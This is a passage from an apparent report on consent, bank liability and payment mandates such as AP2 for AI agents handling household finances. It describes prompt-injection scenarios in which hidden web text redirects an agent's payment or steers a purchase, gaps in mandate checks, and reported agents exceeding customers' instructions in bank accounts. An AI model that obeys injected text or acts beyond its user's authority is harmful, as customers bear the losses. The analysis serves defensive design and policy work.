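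This approach handles the electricity contract well. The agent would cancel the streaming service without asking and request approval for the other three changes, and three requests a month are too few to wear anyone down. But the agent has to recognise that the insurance change is consequential, even though it looks like any other saving. It also has to describe the change properly. "Lower your car insurance by $20 a month?" is accurate, and she would probably say yes, but she needs to see the extra $1,000 on the same screen.

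Approving the final step also gives her no control over what the agent reads or shares beforehand. To compare insurance prices, it may search years of email and send her driving record to several companies. If it has to ask for her consent to those steps too, the number of requests rises quickly. If it doesn't, she could refuse every offer and still have shared far more than she intended.

### Putting duties on the company

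A third group of writers thinks consent cannot be relied on this heavily, however well a company designs it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who describes the impossible burden that notices place on individuals, and critics such as Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who doubt that such disclosures are useful. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's own evidence supports that criticism. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) called notice and choice "a great place to start, but a terrible place to finish". He favours support like the help millions of people get with filing their taxes.

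Agents strengthen this argument. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that consumer protection laws assume a human buyer receives information and makes a judgment before buying. That assumption fails if the agent decides without meaningful review. Car manufacturers have to make brakes that work, rather than ask buyers for informed consent to weak ones. On this view, the maker of an agent should likewise have to make it reasonably safe for someone who never opens the settings.

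For this household, a duty might forbid the agent to reduce insurance cover without showing the cost of a claim. Another could make the company pay the exit fee if the agent signed a long contract on a vague instruction. A duty of loyalty would stop the agent from choosing the electricity supplier that pays the company the largest commission. The husband's phone is the strongest case for duties, because his wife's agreement isn't his, however often or carefully she gives it.

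But a duty can't determine what the household wants. A couple with $20,000 in savings might sensibly choose the higher deductible, while a couple with $300 might not be able to repair the car after an accident. Forbidding the change would cost the first couple $240 a year, and requiring the agent to ask them would mean relying on consent again.

Enforcement is also difficult. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar who applies agency law to AI, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability. Until it exists, a duty of loyalty may be hard to check. It may also be unclear who owes the duty. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts,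 points out that one task may pass through a model, a tool and a data service from different companies, while existing laws assign duties to roles that don't match this chain.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks once the four changes are taken one at a time:

| Change | Would one agreement at the start be enough? | Would asking at the time be enough? | What would a duty add? |
|---|---|---|---|
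| Streaming service | Yes, if she knew the agent could cancel subscriptions | Yes, but hardly necessary | Little |
| Electricity contract | Only if she had agreed to long contracts and exit fees | Yes, if the screen shows both | Someone to pay if the agent did not ask |
| Insurance deductible | Only if she had agreed to reduced cover | Yes, if the screen shows the cost of a claim | A requirement to show that cost |
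| Husband's phone | No | Only if the agent asks him | Protection for someone who is not the customer |

By any of these standards, "lower my bills" is too vague to count as informed consent to the insurance change, though it could count for the streaming service. A company that wants to rely on a single agreement would have to limit its agent to changes like the streaming one, or write specific limits and make sure the user has understood them.

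### Whether anyone has tested the disclosures

Informed consent requires understanding, so a warning or settings page should be judged by whether people who have seen it can correctly say what the agent may do. There is very little evidence that any current practice meets this standard.

OpenAI puts an orange shield with an exclamation mark next to features whose risks the industry has not fully addressed, most often prompt injection. According to *Elevated Risk labels*, users will typically find guidance beside the label on what could go wrong. This is better than a line in a long policy because the warning appears where the user makes the choice. But OpenAI reports no test of whether people understand the warning, and the word "elevated" doesn't indicate how likely an attack is or how much it could cost.

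The label also has legal consequences. OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties and says people should turn them on only if they understand and accept the extra risk. A user who clicks past the label may therefore have weaker protection without understanding the risk any better. OpenAI may remove a label once it considers the risk reasonably mitigated, so someone could take a missing label to mean a feature is safe.

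Staged permissions start an agent with little authority and add more over time. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes one version. The agent does routine jobs, such as renewing a subscription, within a spending limit and a list of approved services. To book or buy, it needs authority that other parties can verify. The woman could let the agent look for savings for a month, and see some of its judgment, before deciding whether it may switch suppliers. However, success with streaming services is weak evidence of how it would handle insurance.

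*How Agents Ask for Permission* found that commercial agents usually let users change their rules later, an option that the academic designs it reviewed mostly left out. The exception was the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, where the researchers could not set any rules when they tried it in mid-2026. They examined how permissions worked but did not measure whether ordinary users understood them.

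People might learn more from a trial run. The agent would work on the real bills for two weeks but stop before every commitment, then list what it would have done. The woman would see the deductible in the list and could forbid insurance changes before any took effect. There appears to be no published test of this with financial agents. A trial might still not show what the agent would later do, because suppliers may make their final offers only to a customer who is ready to sign, and an agent that samples its answers may choose differently the next time.

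Medical research staff often check that volunteers understand a study before they join, for example by asking them to explain it. An agent could ask, "Can I change your insurance without checking with you?" and explain again if the answer is wrong. Unlike the other practices, this one measures understanding, and the company could publish how many people got each question wrong. People might still click until they find the right answer, and a quiz could put off customers with low literacy, who may have the most to gain from an agent's help.

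Plain summaries of an agent's actions can correct a user's mistaken belief, but only after the agent has acted. Jenkins and colleagues argue that real oversight also needs the power and authority to intervene, and a procedure for putting things right. A monthly message that reads "I raised your deductible to $1,500" is useful if it includes a button to restore the old deductible and the insurer allows the change.

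Agents could also write the disclosures. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) discusses using AI to replace standard information, much of which is irrelevant to any particular customer, with information tailored to each one. For this household, that could mean one sentence about the deductible instead of 30 pages of terms. Tailoring would also let the company seeking the customer's agreement decide what they see, so an outside party would need to check for omissions.

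Researchers could compare these practices fairly cheaply by showing the same agent to several groups, each with a different disclosure, and asking everyone what the agent would do with ten new bills. The best disclosure would be the one that led to the most accurate predictions, regardless of how informed people said they felt.

### People whose judgment varies

Some people can make good decisions about money most of the time, but not always. Someone with bipolar disorder may spend far more than they can afford during a manic episode and regret it afterwards. The diagnosis does not mean the person can't consent, and a company that refused them an agent would deny them a tool that could help.

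People with bipolar disorder may want help with impulsive spending. *Assessing Acceptance and Privacy Preferences of Third-party Financial Data Sharing* (2026) surveyed them about letting others see their financial data. Respondents who had asked for help with impulsive spending appeared more open to it, with an average score of 4.9 compared with 3.8 for those who had not. People who found it easier to trust banks also scored higher. The difference between those who had asked for help and those who had not may reflect who chooses to ask, rather than an effect of asking. Being willing to share data is also very different from being willing to let an agent act.

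For these users, being able to change their minds can cause harm as well as prevent it. A person who is well might set a limit of $100 a day, then raise it to $5,000 at three in the morning during an episode. The agent would have valid permission from someone who would have refused a week earlier. One answer is to let users reduce the agent's authority immediately, but make any increase wait 48 hours or require approval from a second person whom the user chose in advance. The delay would sometimes frustrate users who were well and needed to pay for an urgent repair, so they would need another way to pay.

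Dementia raises a different problem, because the person may not recover the ability to review the agent. An always-on agent could keep acting for years with permission from someone who no longer remembers giving it. Asking for fresh agreement every few months would at least give a relative or a bank a chance to notice the decline. But if the person can no longer understand the question, clicking "agree" again is not informed consent, and someone with legal authority over their finances has to decide.

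### Joint account holders and others who never agreed

The Plaid plaintiffs alleged that one person's login also exposed information about joint account holders, authorised users and children. Nobody had shown the joint holders or children any screen. Two plaintiffs, Carrie Anderson and James Cottle, said their own bank passwords gave access to a child's account.

An agent makes this more serious because it can act on what it reads. If the wife connects the joint account, the agent can see her husband's payments to a therapist or a divorce lawyer, and may mention them in a summary of the couple's spending. A detailed record of the agent's actions protects her but exposes more about him. Jenkins and colleagues describe this conflict more generally, arguing that the logs that make a system accountable can also become surveillance.

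Requiring both holders to approve everything would be stricter than the rules of many joint accounts, which let either person spend alone. Under a more practical default, one holder could connect an agent to read the account, the other would be notified, and both would have to agree before the agent changed a shared contract. Changing the husband's phone plan would need only his approval.

Even a notice to the other account holder can do harm. A woman planning to leave an abusive husband might use an agent to work out whether she can afford rent, and an automatic message to him about it could put her in danger. If the husband had connected the agent instead, an automatic message to her could be her only way to learn that it was reporting on her spending.

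## US banks, account passwords and who pays for a wrong payment

A US customer who gives an agent their bank password will probably bear the loss if the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong place. Under the main US payment law, liability depends mostly on whether the customer handed over the password, not on whether they gave informed consent to what the agent did with it. Several large banks added much the same rule to their own terms in 2026. No court appears to have ruled on such a payment yet.

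### What the banks found in customers' accounts

On 22 October 2026 Axios reported that large US banks had detected outside AI agents in customers' accounts. According to Mint's summary of the report, *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*, some agents had logins that customers had given them, some had contacted bank call centres, and some appeared to be acting independently of the customer.

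Axios relied on unnamed sources. Two people then confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions came only from Axios. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes this, and adds that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. A person familiar with the bank told Reuters the same, according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*.

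A bank also can't easily tell whether an agent has overreached, because it sees the login and the clicks but not the customer's instructions. An agent that calls about a $35 fee may be acting on its own, or its user may have told it to get the fee refunded.

The only published count comes from Charles Schwab, whose chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the brokerage blocks agents' attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week. He thought the number was low because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives, though Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises.

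### How five banks responded

| Bank | What an outside agent may do | Who pays for its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Nothing on its platforms, where it has begun blocking agents | Not reported |
| Bank of America | Less than before: the bank is limiting agents' access to deposits and wants a person to approve money leaving an account | The bank is still working this out |
| JPMorgan Chase | Read balances through providers such as Plaid, but not log in or move money | The customer, under the bank's terms |
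| Citi | Read data through certain approved providers, but not log in or make transactions | The customer, according to The Blaze (2026) |
| Wells Fargo | Use the account with the customer's permission, though the bank may block it at any time | The customer, under the bank's terms |

JPMorgan Chase bans outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, but its terms also cover agents that get in anyway. Under its website's *Terms of use*, customers are "responsible for any actions or errors" that result when an agent misinterprets their instructions or exceeds its authority. Under a separate digital services agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

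Wells Fargo chose to allow agents and put the risk on the customer. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank told customers that from 24 November, requests from an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". National Law Review reports that under the full clause, customers' use of agents is "at your own risk" and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor them.

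Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version effective from May, let customers appoint a delegate, such as a relative who helps with bills. The delegate's transactions counted as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". But delegates got their own username and password, and customers could limit what they did or give a guest view-only access. An agent with a shared password has no such limits. Wells Fargo could arguably make agents safer by giving them the kind of restricted access it already offers people.

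Bank of America has advised customers not to share their login with anyone, including AI tools that offer to act for them, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. The bank is also working with agent providers to avoid cases in which customers cannot trace money an agent has moved, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). It intends to keep its restrictions on AI agents' access to accounts until it has settled who is liable.

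### Security and cheap deposits

Banks have good security reasons for keeping agents out. When a customer shares a password with an agent, the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. Password sharing also weakens checks meant to confirm that the customer is present, because customers who want the agent to work will help it pass those checks.

Banks also have a financial reason. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so $10,000 left there earns about $10 a year. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 3.3% to 5% would earn the customer $330 to $500 a year. Apollo Global Management's chief economist, Torsten Slok, warned that agents could do this automatically for many households. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined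 earnings.

The banks' security concerns could be genuine even though the restrictions also protect their profits, but the two motives lead to different policies. A bank worried only about theft could let an agent move money between the customer's own accounts, including one at another bank, and block payments to anyone else. JPMorgan Chase is instead building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The bank evidently doesn't object to automatic transfers in themselves.

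### The case for supporting customers' agents

David Sacks, a technology investor, argued days after the Axios report that banks should support agents that act for the customer. The Blaze quotes him as saying that most of the reported activity involved customers who had shared their logins, which might break a bank's terms but was "in no way" a cyberattack. He cited American Express, whose customers can connect to Muse through an authorised link that lets them grant, limit and revoke access.

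Sacks partly agrees with the banks. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and wrote that full access with the customer's login is a different category of risk. He and the banks therefore disagree mainly about what should come next, and whether banks should build a safe way for outside agents to pay.

*Delegation Rights*, the economics paper that proposes a right to delegate, argues that if a bank can block any agent at will, customers and agent developers have less reason to invest in tools for that bank, because it can shut them out or demand a share of the benefit once the work is done. The paper also argues that if customers have an absolute right to use any agent, developers have too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm falls on the bank and other people. It proposes certification as a compromise. A bank could refuse an agent that failed standards on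 matters such as the customer's permission, revocation and record-keeping, but could not refuse one that met them merely because it was automated.

The paper's simulations use assumed values, so they do not show how much customers would gain. Someone would also have to write the certification standards and test the agents. Some of the other tools could arrive sooner. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol for notifying companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, and JPMorgan Chase's website terms already require agents to identify themselves. The six banks that published principles for agents in September also want an agent's involvement to be disclosed.

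US law does not settle the argument. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, would have required banks to share account data with third parties the customer authorised. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and the April 2026 deadline for the largest banks passed without effect. The CFPB sent a proposed revision for White House review in August 2026 but had not published a final rule by early November, so it was still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who can act as a customer's representative.

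### What makes a transfer unauthorised

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers most electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Regulation E contains the Act's detailed rules. Wire transfers mostly fall under separate rules that protect consumers less.

The bank must bear all or most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer. A transfer is unauthorised when someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit from it.

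As an exception, a customer who gives someone a card, code or other means of access is responsible for what that person does until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulation E's official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. If a woman lends her brother her debit card for $30 of groceries and he spends $300, she is responsible for all $300.

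A password counts as a means of access, and Wells Fargo's agreement lists it as one. The exception therefore closely fits a shared login, although it refers to a "person". In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov warned in December 2025 that banks may not be liable for losses caused by an agent the customer had authorised, which could leave consumers unprotected. Reuters' banking source said only that an agent's activity cannot automatically be called unauthorised if the customer shared the login, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

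The exception also gives customers who end an agent's permission a reason to tell the bank as well as change the password. Transfers the agent makes after the bank is notified should no longer fall under the exception. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for these notices by recording the agent's name and provider and by being able to reset the customer's login and registered devices.

Banks cannot use their own terms to take away rights under the Act. JPMorgan Chase acknowledges in its website terms that they do not reduce its legal obligations to clients, and Wells Fargo's rule on delegates applied only where the law allowed it. The new clauses therefore cannot make a customer pay for a plain theft. They could matter more where the law is unclear, because a customer who has agreed that the agent's instructions count as her own will find it harder to argue that the agent had no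 authority.

### Whether software can be a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company, and an AI agent is neither. A customer might therefore argue that the exception cannot apply to software and that the bank must refund any payment she didn't want.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the customer to have initiated it. A court could treat the agent's payment in at least three ways:

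| How a court might see the payment | Result for the customer |
|---|---|
| The agent is a tool, so the customer made the payment herself | Not unauthorised |
| The company that runs the agent made the payment, with a login the customer gave it | Not unauthorised, because of the exception |
| Neither the customer nor any other person made the payment | Not unauthorised, because no other person initiated it |

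The customer loses in every row. To win, she would have to show that the payment came from a person she had not given access to, such as a thief. So whether software is a "person" may matter less than who the court thinks was behind the payment.

A customer who gave an agent her password only to get a spending summary has a better argument against liability, because she never authorized it to make transfers. The commentary makes customers liable when someone they gave both the means of access and authority to make transfers exceeds that authority. The bank could reply that the exception itself mentions only access.

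Customers might also rely on Regulation E's separate error rules, which cover incorrect transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly end up paying for agents' mistakes. Its example is an AI ordering system that asked a restaurant for 260 chicken nuggets, a mistake kitchen staff could easily catch. If another agent filled the order and charged the customer, the mistake could go through. But a bank that sent the exact amount requested to the payee it was given would have a strong case that its transfer was correct.

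The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, is unsure how far the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to agents' transactions. It lists this among the potential legal gaps but does not call for immediate new regulation.

### One $2,000 payment, three causes

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner has given an AI agent her bank login to pay household bills. She owes a roofer a $200 deposit now and another $2,000 when the roof is finished. If she then finds that $2,000 has left her checking account, who bears the loss depends on how that happened.

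#### A thief uses the login

Suppose a criminal stole her password from the agent's maker and sent the money to himself. She gave the password to the company, not to the thief, so the transfer is unauthorised. Her share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it:

| When the $2,000 leaves the account | The most she can lose from it |
|---|---|
| Before she learns of the theft, which she then reports within two business days | $50 |
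| More than two business days after she learned of the theft, while she still hasn't reported it | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier theft that she never reported | $2,000 |

The bank can charge the customer the higher amounts only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented the transfer. Carelessness with the password does not raise the limits on what the customer owes.

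She may still have trouble getting the money back. The bank may think her agent made the payment, since the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. The Act puts the burden of proof on the bank, but someone who has never shared a password can avoid that dispute.

#### The agent misreads an instruction

Now suppose she wrote "Pay the roofer his $200 deposit, then $2,000 when the job's done", and the agent sent the $2,000 immediately. She gave the agent the login and permission to pay the roofer, so the bank will almost certainly treat the payment as authorised. She also received some benefit, because the money counts towards a bill she was going to owe.

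An honest roofer could return the $2,000 or keep it as an early payment. If he keeps it and goes out of business before finishing the roof, she has lost the protection she would have had by paying at the end. She could ask the agent's maker to compensate her, but its terms may rule that out. Backbase, which sells banking software, quotes a speaker who thinks many consumer AI tools have arbitration clauses that would stop customers from getting redress.

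#### A web page manipulates the agent

In the last version, the agent looks up the roofer's website to check his payment details. Hidden text on a fake page gives the full $2,000 as due today and lists a criminal's account for the payment. The agent treats this information as genuine and sends the money.

The bank can argue that this is the same as the misread instruction. The homeowner gave the agent access, the agent made a bad payment, and the criminal never had her password.

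She can reply that the criminal initiated the payment and used her agent to carry it out. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the customer's means of access through fraud. The CFPB has applied this to cases where a scammer tricked customers into revealing their login details and then moved the money. But if a scammer persuades customers to send the money themselves, the transfer generally counts as authorised. Prompt injection fits neither case, because the criminal neither had the login nor deceived the customer. Whether such a payment counts as unauthorised is probably the most important untested question about agents and bank accounts.

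### How credit cards differ

Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, a credit cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. This limit does not rise if the cardholder reports the problem late, as it does for bank accounts. But a cardholder who lends someone a card is still responsible if that person overspends. Kiplinger compares an agent to someone given a credit card to make a purchase, because the bank will treat a wrong purchase as authorised.

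Credit cards have other advantages. When a thief empties a checking account, a rent check may bounce while the bank investigates. A credit cardholder can usually withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. She can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to deliver, normally within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. This helps if the agent buys from a fake shop, but not if an honest shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

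The official commentary on credit cards also treats fraud slightly more broadly. Under it, unauthorised use includes a transaction that a person initiated through fraud, even if that person did not obtain the card. A homeowner whose AI agent was manipulated could argue that this covers her case.

| Cause of the $2,000 payment | From a bank account | By credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her details | She loses at most $50 if she reports promptly | She loses at most $50 |
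| The agent misreads an instruction | She probably bears the full amount unless the payee returns it | The same, unless the seller accepts a return or failed to deliver as agreed |
| A web page manipulates the agent | Untested, and the bank has the stronger argument | Untested, but she has a better argument, especially if nothing arrives |

Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that customers are highly unlikely to get their money back if an agent does something wrong. That prediction is fair if the agent misreads an instruction, but it is too pessimistic for theft and may be too pessimistic if someone manipulates the agent into making a credit card purchase.

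### American Express and Link

A card company can promise more than the law requires. Fortune (2026) reported that American Express pledged in April 2026 to protect customers from erroneous transactions, including wrong purchases, by agents registered with it. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that currently offers such protection.

American Express expects the promise to pay for itself. Gebb, an executive there, told Fortune that agents will improve and that customers who feel safe using them will buy more on the company's network. The company already handles disputes, and it gives payment details only to agents it has verified.

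American Express's system also records what the customer intended to buy, according to the company's *The next generation of commerce*. Tearsheet, a financial news site, explains that payment systems normally check whether the customer authorised a transaction, but disputes over agents' purchases also raise the question of whether the transaction matched what the customer meant. American Express both issues cards and runs the network, so it can compare the recorded intention with the order more easily than a bank that issues a Visa card.

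The comparison will work best for specific instructions. If the record reads "white trainers, child's size 3, under $60", a size 4 is clearly wrong. If the customer asked for "good trainers" and dislikes the pair the agent chose, it is hard to call the purchase an error. The record could also be wrong if the agent's software misunderstood the customer before saving the instruction.

Stripe's Link, the wallet Muse can use, offers one-time cards and free returns on eligible orders. But Stripe does not appear to have promised to refund a purchase just because the agent made the wrong choice.

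| Agent's mistake | American Express, with a registered agent | Stripe's Link |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong size of shoe | Covered by the pledge | Returnable if the order is eligible |
| Books a non-refundable hotel room on the wrong date | Should be covered if American Express accepts that it was an error | No apparent promise of a refund |
| Sends $2,000 from a bank account using the customer's login | Not covered, because it is not a card payment | Not covered, because Link did not make the payment |

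A customer can also save an American Express card in Link. It is unclear whether American Express would treat a purchase through Link as one made by a registered agent, so anyone who chooses the card for this protection should check how the agent will pay.

### UK and EU rules

UK customers have much stronger protection when someone tricks them into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*. If the fake page had deceived the homeowner herself, a UK bank would probably have had to refund her. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the page deceives only her agent, and it would not cover an honest misreading, because that involves no fraud. The EU has no general rule requiring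 refunds when customers are tricked into paying. Its current law, the second Payment Services Directive, requires banks to refund payments to which the customer did not consent. The customer normally bears no more than €50 of the loss but can lose this protection through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that giving an agent the password qualifies. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on new rules that would add refunds for scams in which a criminal impersonates the customer's bank, but because of the long transition period, the existing directive still governs payments in 2026. In the US, the National Consumer Law Center has recommended updating the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and considering the UK as a model. In written testimony, NCLC (2025) argued that more would be done to prevent fraud if the sending and receiving institutions shared the losses instead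 of pushing them onto consumers.

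## Signed payment mandates and the six banks' principles

When a customer disputes a payment her agent made, the bank usually has no record of what she told the agent to do. A payment mandate would give the bank a signed record of what she authorised. Because the mandate is machine-readable, the shop and the card company can check an order against it before any money moves. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open design for such mandates, in September 2025. Work on the specification has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in. Its head, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need proof of human authorisation that others can verify.

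Shops also want this proof, because they can lose the money from a disputed purchase unless they show that the cardholder authorised the payment. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that this is harder when an agent placed the order. Without an accepted form of proof, shops are likely to rely on their existing fraud checks, which would block many agents.

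### What the user signs

Version 0.2 of AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the credential provider, which is the company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet. It also goes to the card network if the network takes part in the check. Older descriptions of AP2 use the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.

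If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop sends back a signed offer. A screen then shows the user the order and the card, and she approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs both mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this screen the trusted surface and doesn't allow a language model to run it. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could show her one order and get her signature for another.

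If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, the agent cannot show her a final order. Instead, it restates what it thinks she wants and drafts conditions for the purchase, which she approves on the same kind of screen. These signed conditions are called open mandates, and they name the agent that may use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates for that order with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider must then use ordinary software, not a language model, to check that the order meets every condition.

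### One purchase, from request to receipt

In an invented example, a runner is looking at blue running shoes that cost $140. On Monday she tells her agent, "Buy these running shoes in size 42 if they fall below $120 before Friday." The agent could turn her request into these conditions:

| Part of the request | What the open mandates contain | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| "These running shoes in size 42" | The product code for the blue pair in size 42 | The shop |
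| One pair, which she did not need to say | A quantity of 1 | The shop |
| "Below $120" | A maximum payment of 11,999 cents | The credential provider and, if involved, the card network |
| "Before Friday" | An expiry time at the end of Thursday | Everyone who receives the mandates |
| Which shop and card to use, which she did not mention | A list of allowed shops and cards, if the agent includes one | The shop and the credential provider |

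The standard conditions have no separate field for size or colour. Both are part of the product code. In one example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a single code stands for a gold trainer in a women's size 9. The price limit is inclusive, so "below $120" becomes a limit of $119.99.

The agent decides when to buy the shoes, how to have them delivered and, if the list has several shops, which shop to use. It may buy on Wednesday at $118 even if the price would have dropped to $99 on Thursday.

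On Wednesday the shoes fall to $112, and delivery costs $6. The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The shop signs an offer for one blue pair in size 42 at a total of $118.
2. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $118 and sends it, with the open one, to the credential provider.
3. The credential provider checks the amount, the expiry time and any limits on shop and card, then releases a payment token.
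4. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the product code and the quantity.
5. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
6. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

The runner's limit is in the payment mandate, which nobody checks until the shop has signed its offer. The shop therefore can't raise its price to $119.99 unless the agent reveals the limit while shopping.

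Changing one detail of the order gives different results:

| What the agent tries to buy | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The blue pair for $125 in total | The credential provider refuses to release a token |
| The blue pair at $115, plus $9 for delivery | The credential provider refuses, because the total is $124 |
| A black pair for $118 | The shop refuses, unless the agent also listed the code for the black pair |
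| The blue pair plus a $9 subscription, $127 in total | The credential provider refuses because of the amount |
| The blue pair plus a free trial of the subscription, $118 in total | The shop refuses, because the order has one item too many |
| The same trial, mentioned only in the shop's terms | The order goes through |

A properly working agent would wait if the price were $125, so the check matters if someone has manipulated the agent or it has made a mistake. After a refusal, the credential provider or the shop can return an error that brings the runner back to approve the order herself, which is useful if she is willing to pay another $5.

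The $124 order shows how a mandate can differ from what its user meant. She may have meant the limit to cover only the shoes, but it applies to the whole payment, and AP2's standard conditions include no limit on the price of a single item.

Whether the black pair passes the checks depends on how the agent understood "these". It may have taken the word to mean this model of shoe and listed every colour in size 42. The black pair would then pass every check, and the runner could have prevented the purchase only by noticing the list on Monday.

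The free trial shows a weakness in how AP2 divides the checks. The credential provider sees the amount but not the items, so the only party checking for extra items is the shop that added the trial. A dishonest shop could skip the check. The signed mandate and offer would help the runner prove the mismatch later but would not stop the order. If the trial appears only in the shop's terms, the item check cannot detect it. A charge the following month would still fall outside the mandate, because she authorised a single payment.

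### Repeat purchases

An agent with three shops on its list might buy a pair from each, spending $354 without breaking the $119.99 limit on any order. AP2 forbids the agent to use the mandates again unless it receives a rejection of its previous attempt. However, credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. If they don't, the runner depends on her agent's own software to stop after one purchase, and she could end up like the customer whose trading agent bought shares every hour overnight.

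For repeat purchases, AP2 has conditions for frequency and total budget. A household could allow one grocery order a week of up to $80, at one supermarket, for a year, with a total budget of $4,160. This works as a spending cap only if someone other than the agent keeps count.

The AP2 documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents and the total budget in dollars, but one of its examples gives the single-payment maximum as 100.50. Software that confused cents with dollars could set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

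### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows whose key signed the terms and that nobody has changed them since. The key isn't always the user's. AP2 allows the company that supplies the agent to show the user the terms and sign with its own key after she agrees. If she later says the company's screen was misleading, the main evidence of her consent would come from that same company.

A signature does not show that the agent chose the right terms. AP2 does not specify how an agent turns a request into a mandate. Suppose the shoes also come in a trail version with almost the same name, and the agent lists that version's code in the mandate by mistake. The runner glances at the screen and scans her fingerprint to sign. Every later check succeeds because the shop and the credential provider compare the order with the mandate, not with what she typed. Her signature will also count against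 her if she complains.

AP2's designers present signed mandates as their answer to agents that "hallucinate" (make things up). This is a reasonable answer to mistakes the agent makes after the user signs. If the mandate itself is wrong, the user's only protection is to read it carefully, but people in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had not requested, even after setting their own rules. Keeping the user's original words with the mandate would at least make the error easier to find, but AP2 does not require this.

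A signature also does not show that the user understood the terms. The trusted surface is supposed to obtain "informed user consent", but AP2 does not specify how to test whether users understand, and its documentation describes no user trials of these screens. Researchers could run one by showing people the shoe mandate and asking whether the agent may buy a black pair, or pay $124.

Designers also have to decide what such a screen is for. In *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) argue that companies often reduce users' interests to measures such as completed tasks or sales. A company that judges its wallet by completed purchases has little reason to make it warn the runner that she is also agreeing to five other colours.

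### Attacks that AP2 is meant to withstand

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Their security analysis lists threats and countermeasures. For example, each payment mandate contains a reference to its own checkout, so a thief can't use a stolen mandate for a different order. Open mandates contain the agent's public key, so someone who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.

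AP2's designers accept that hidden text may still lead an agent to choose a bad product, but they say the mandate's conditions strictly limit the worst outcome. The runner's agent can spend at most $119.99 on one particular shoe, so the limit is tight as long as someone prevents repeat orders. If she had instead signed a mandate for anything under $120 at any shop, an attacker could steer the agent to a worthless product at $119. These are the designers' arguments about how the protocol should behave, not results from attacks on a working payment system.

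Some requests are hard to write as conditions. One of AP2's examples is to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions have no field for closeness to a stage, and the agent may not be able to list acceptable tickets by their codes before they go on sale. Developers can invent new conditions, but a shop must treat any condition it does not recognise as unmet. For vague requests, the user has to either sign a broad mandate or come back to approve the final order.

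### How Mastercard and Visa handle agents

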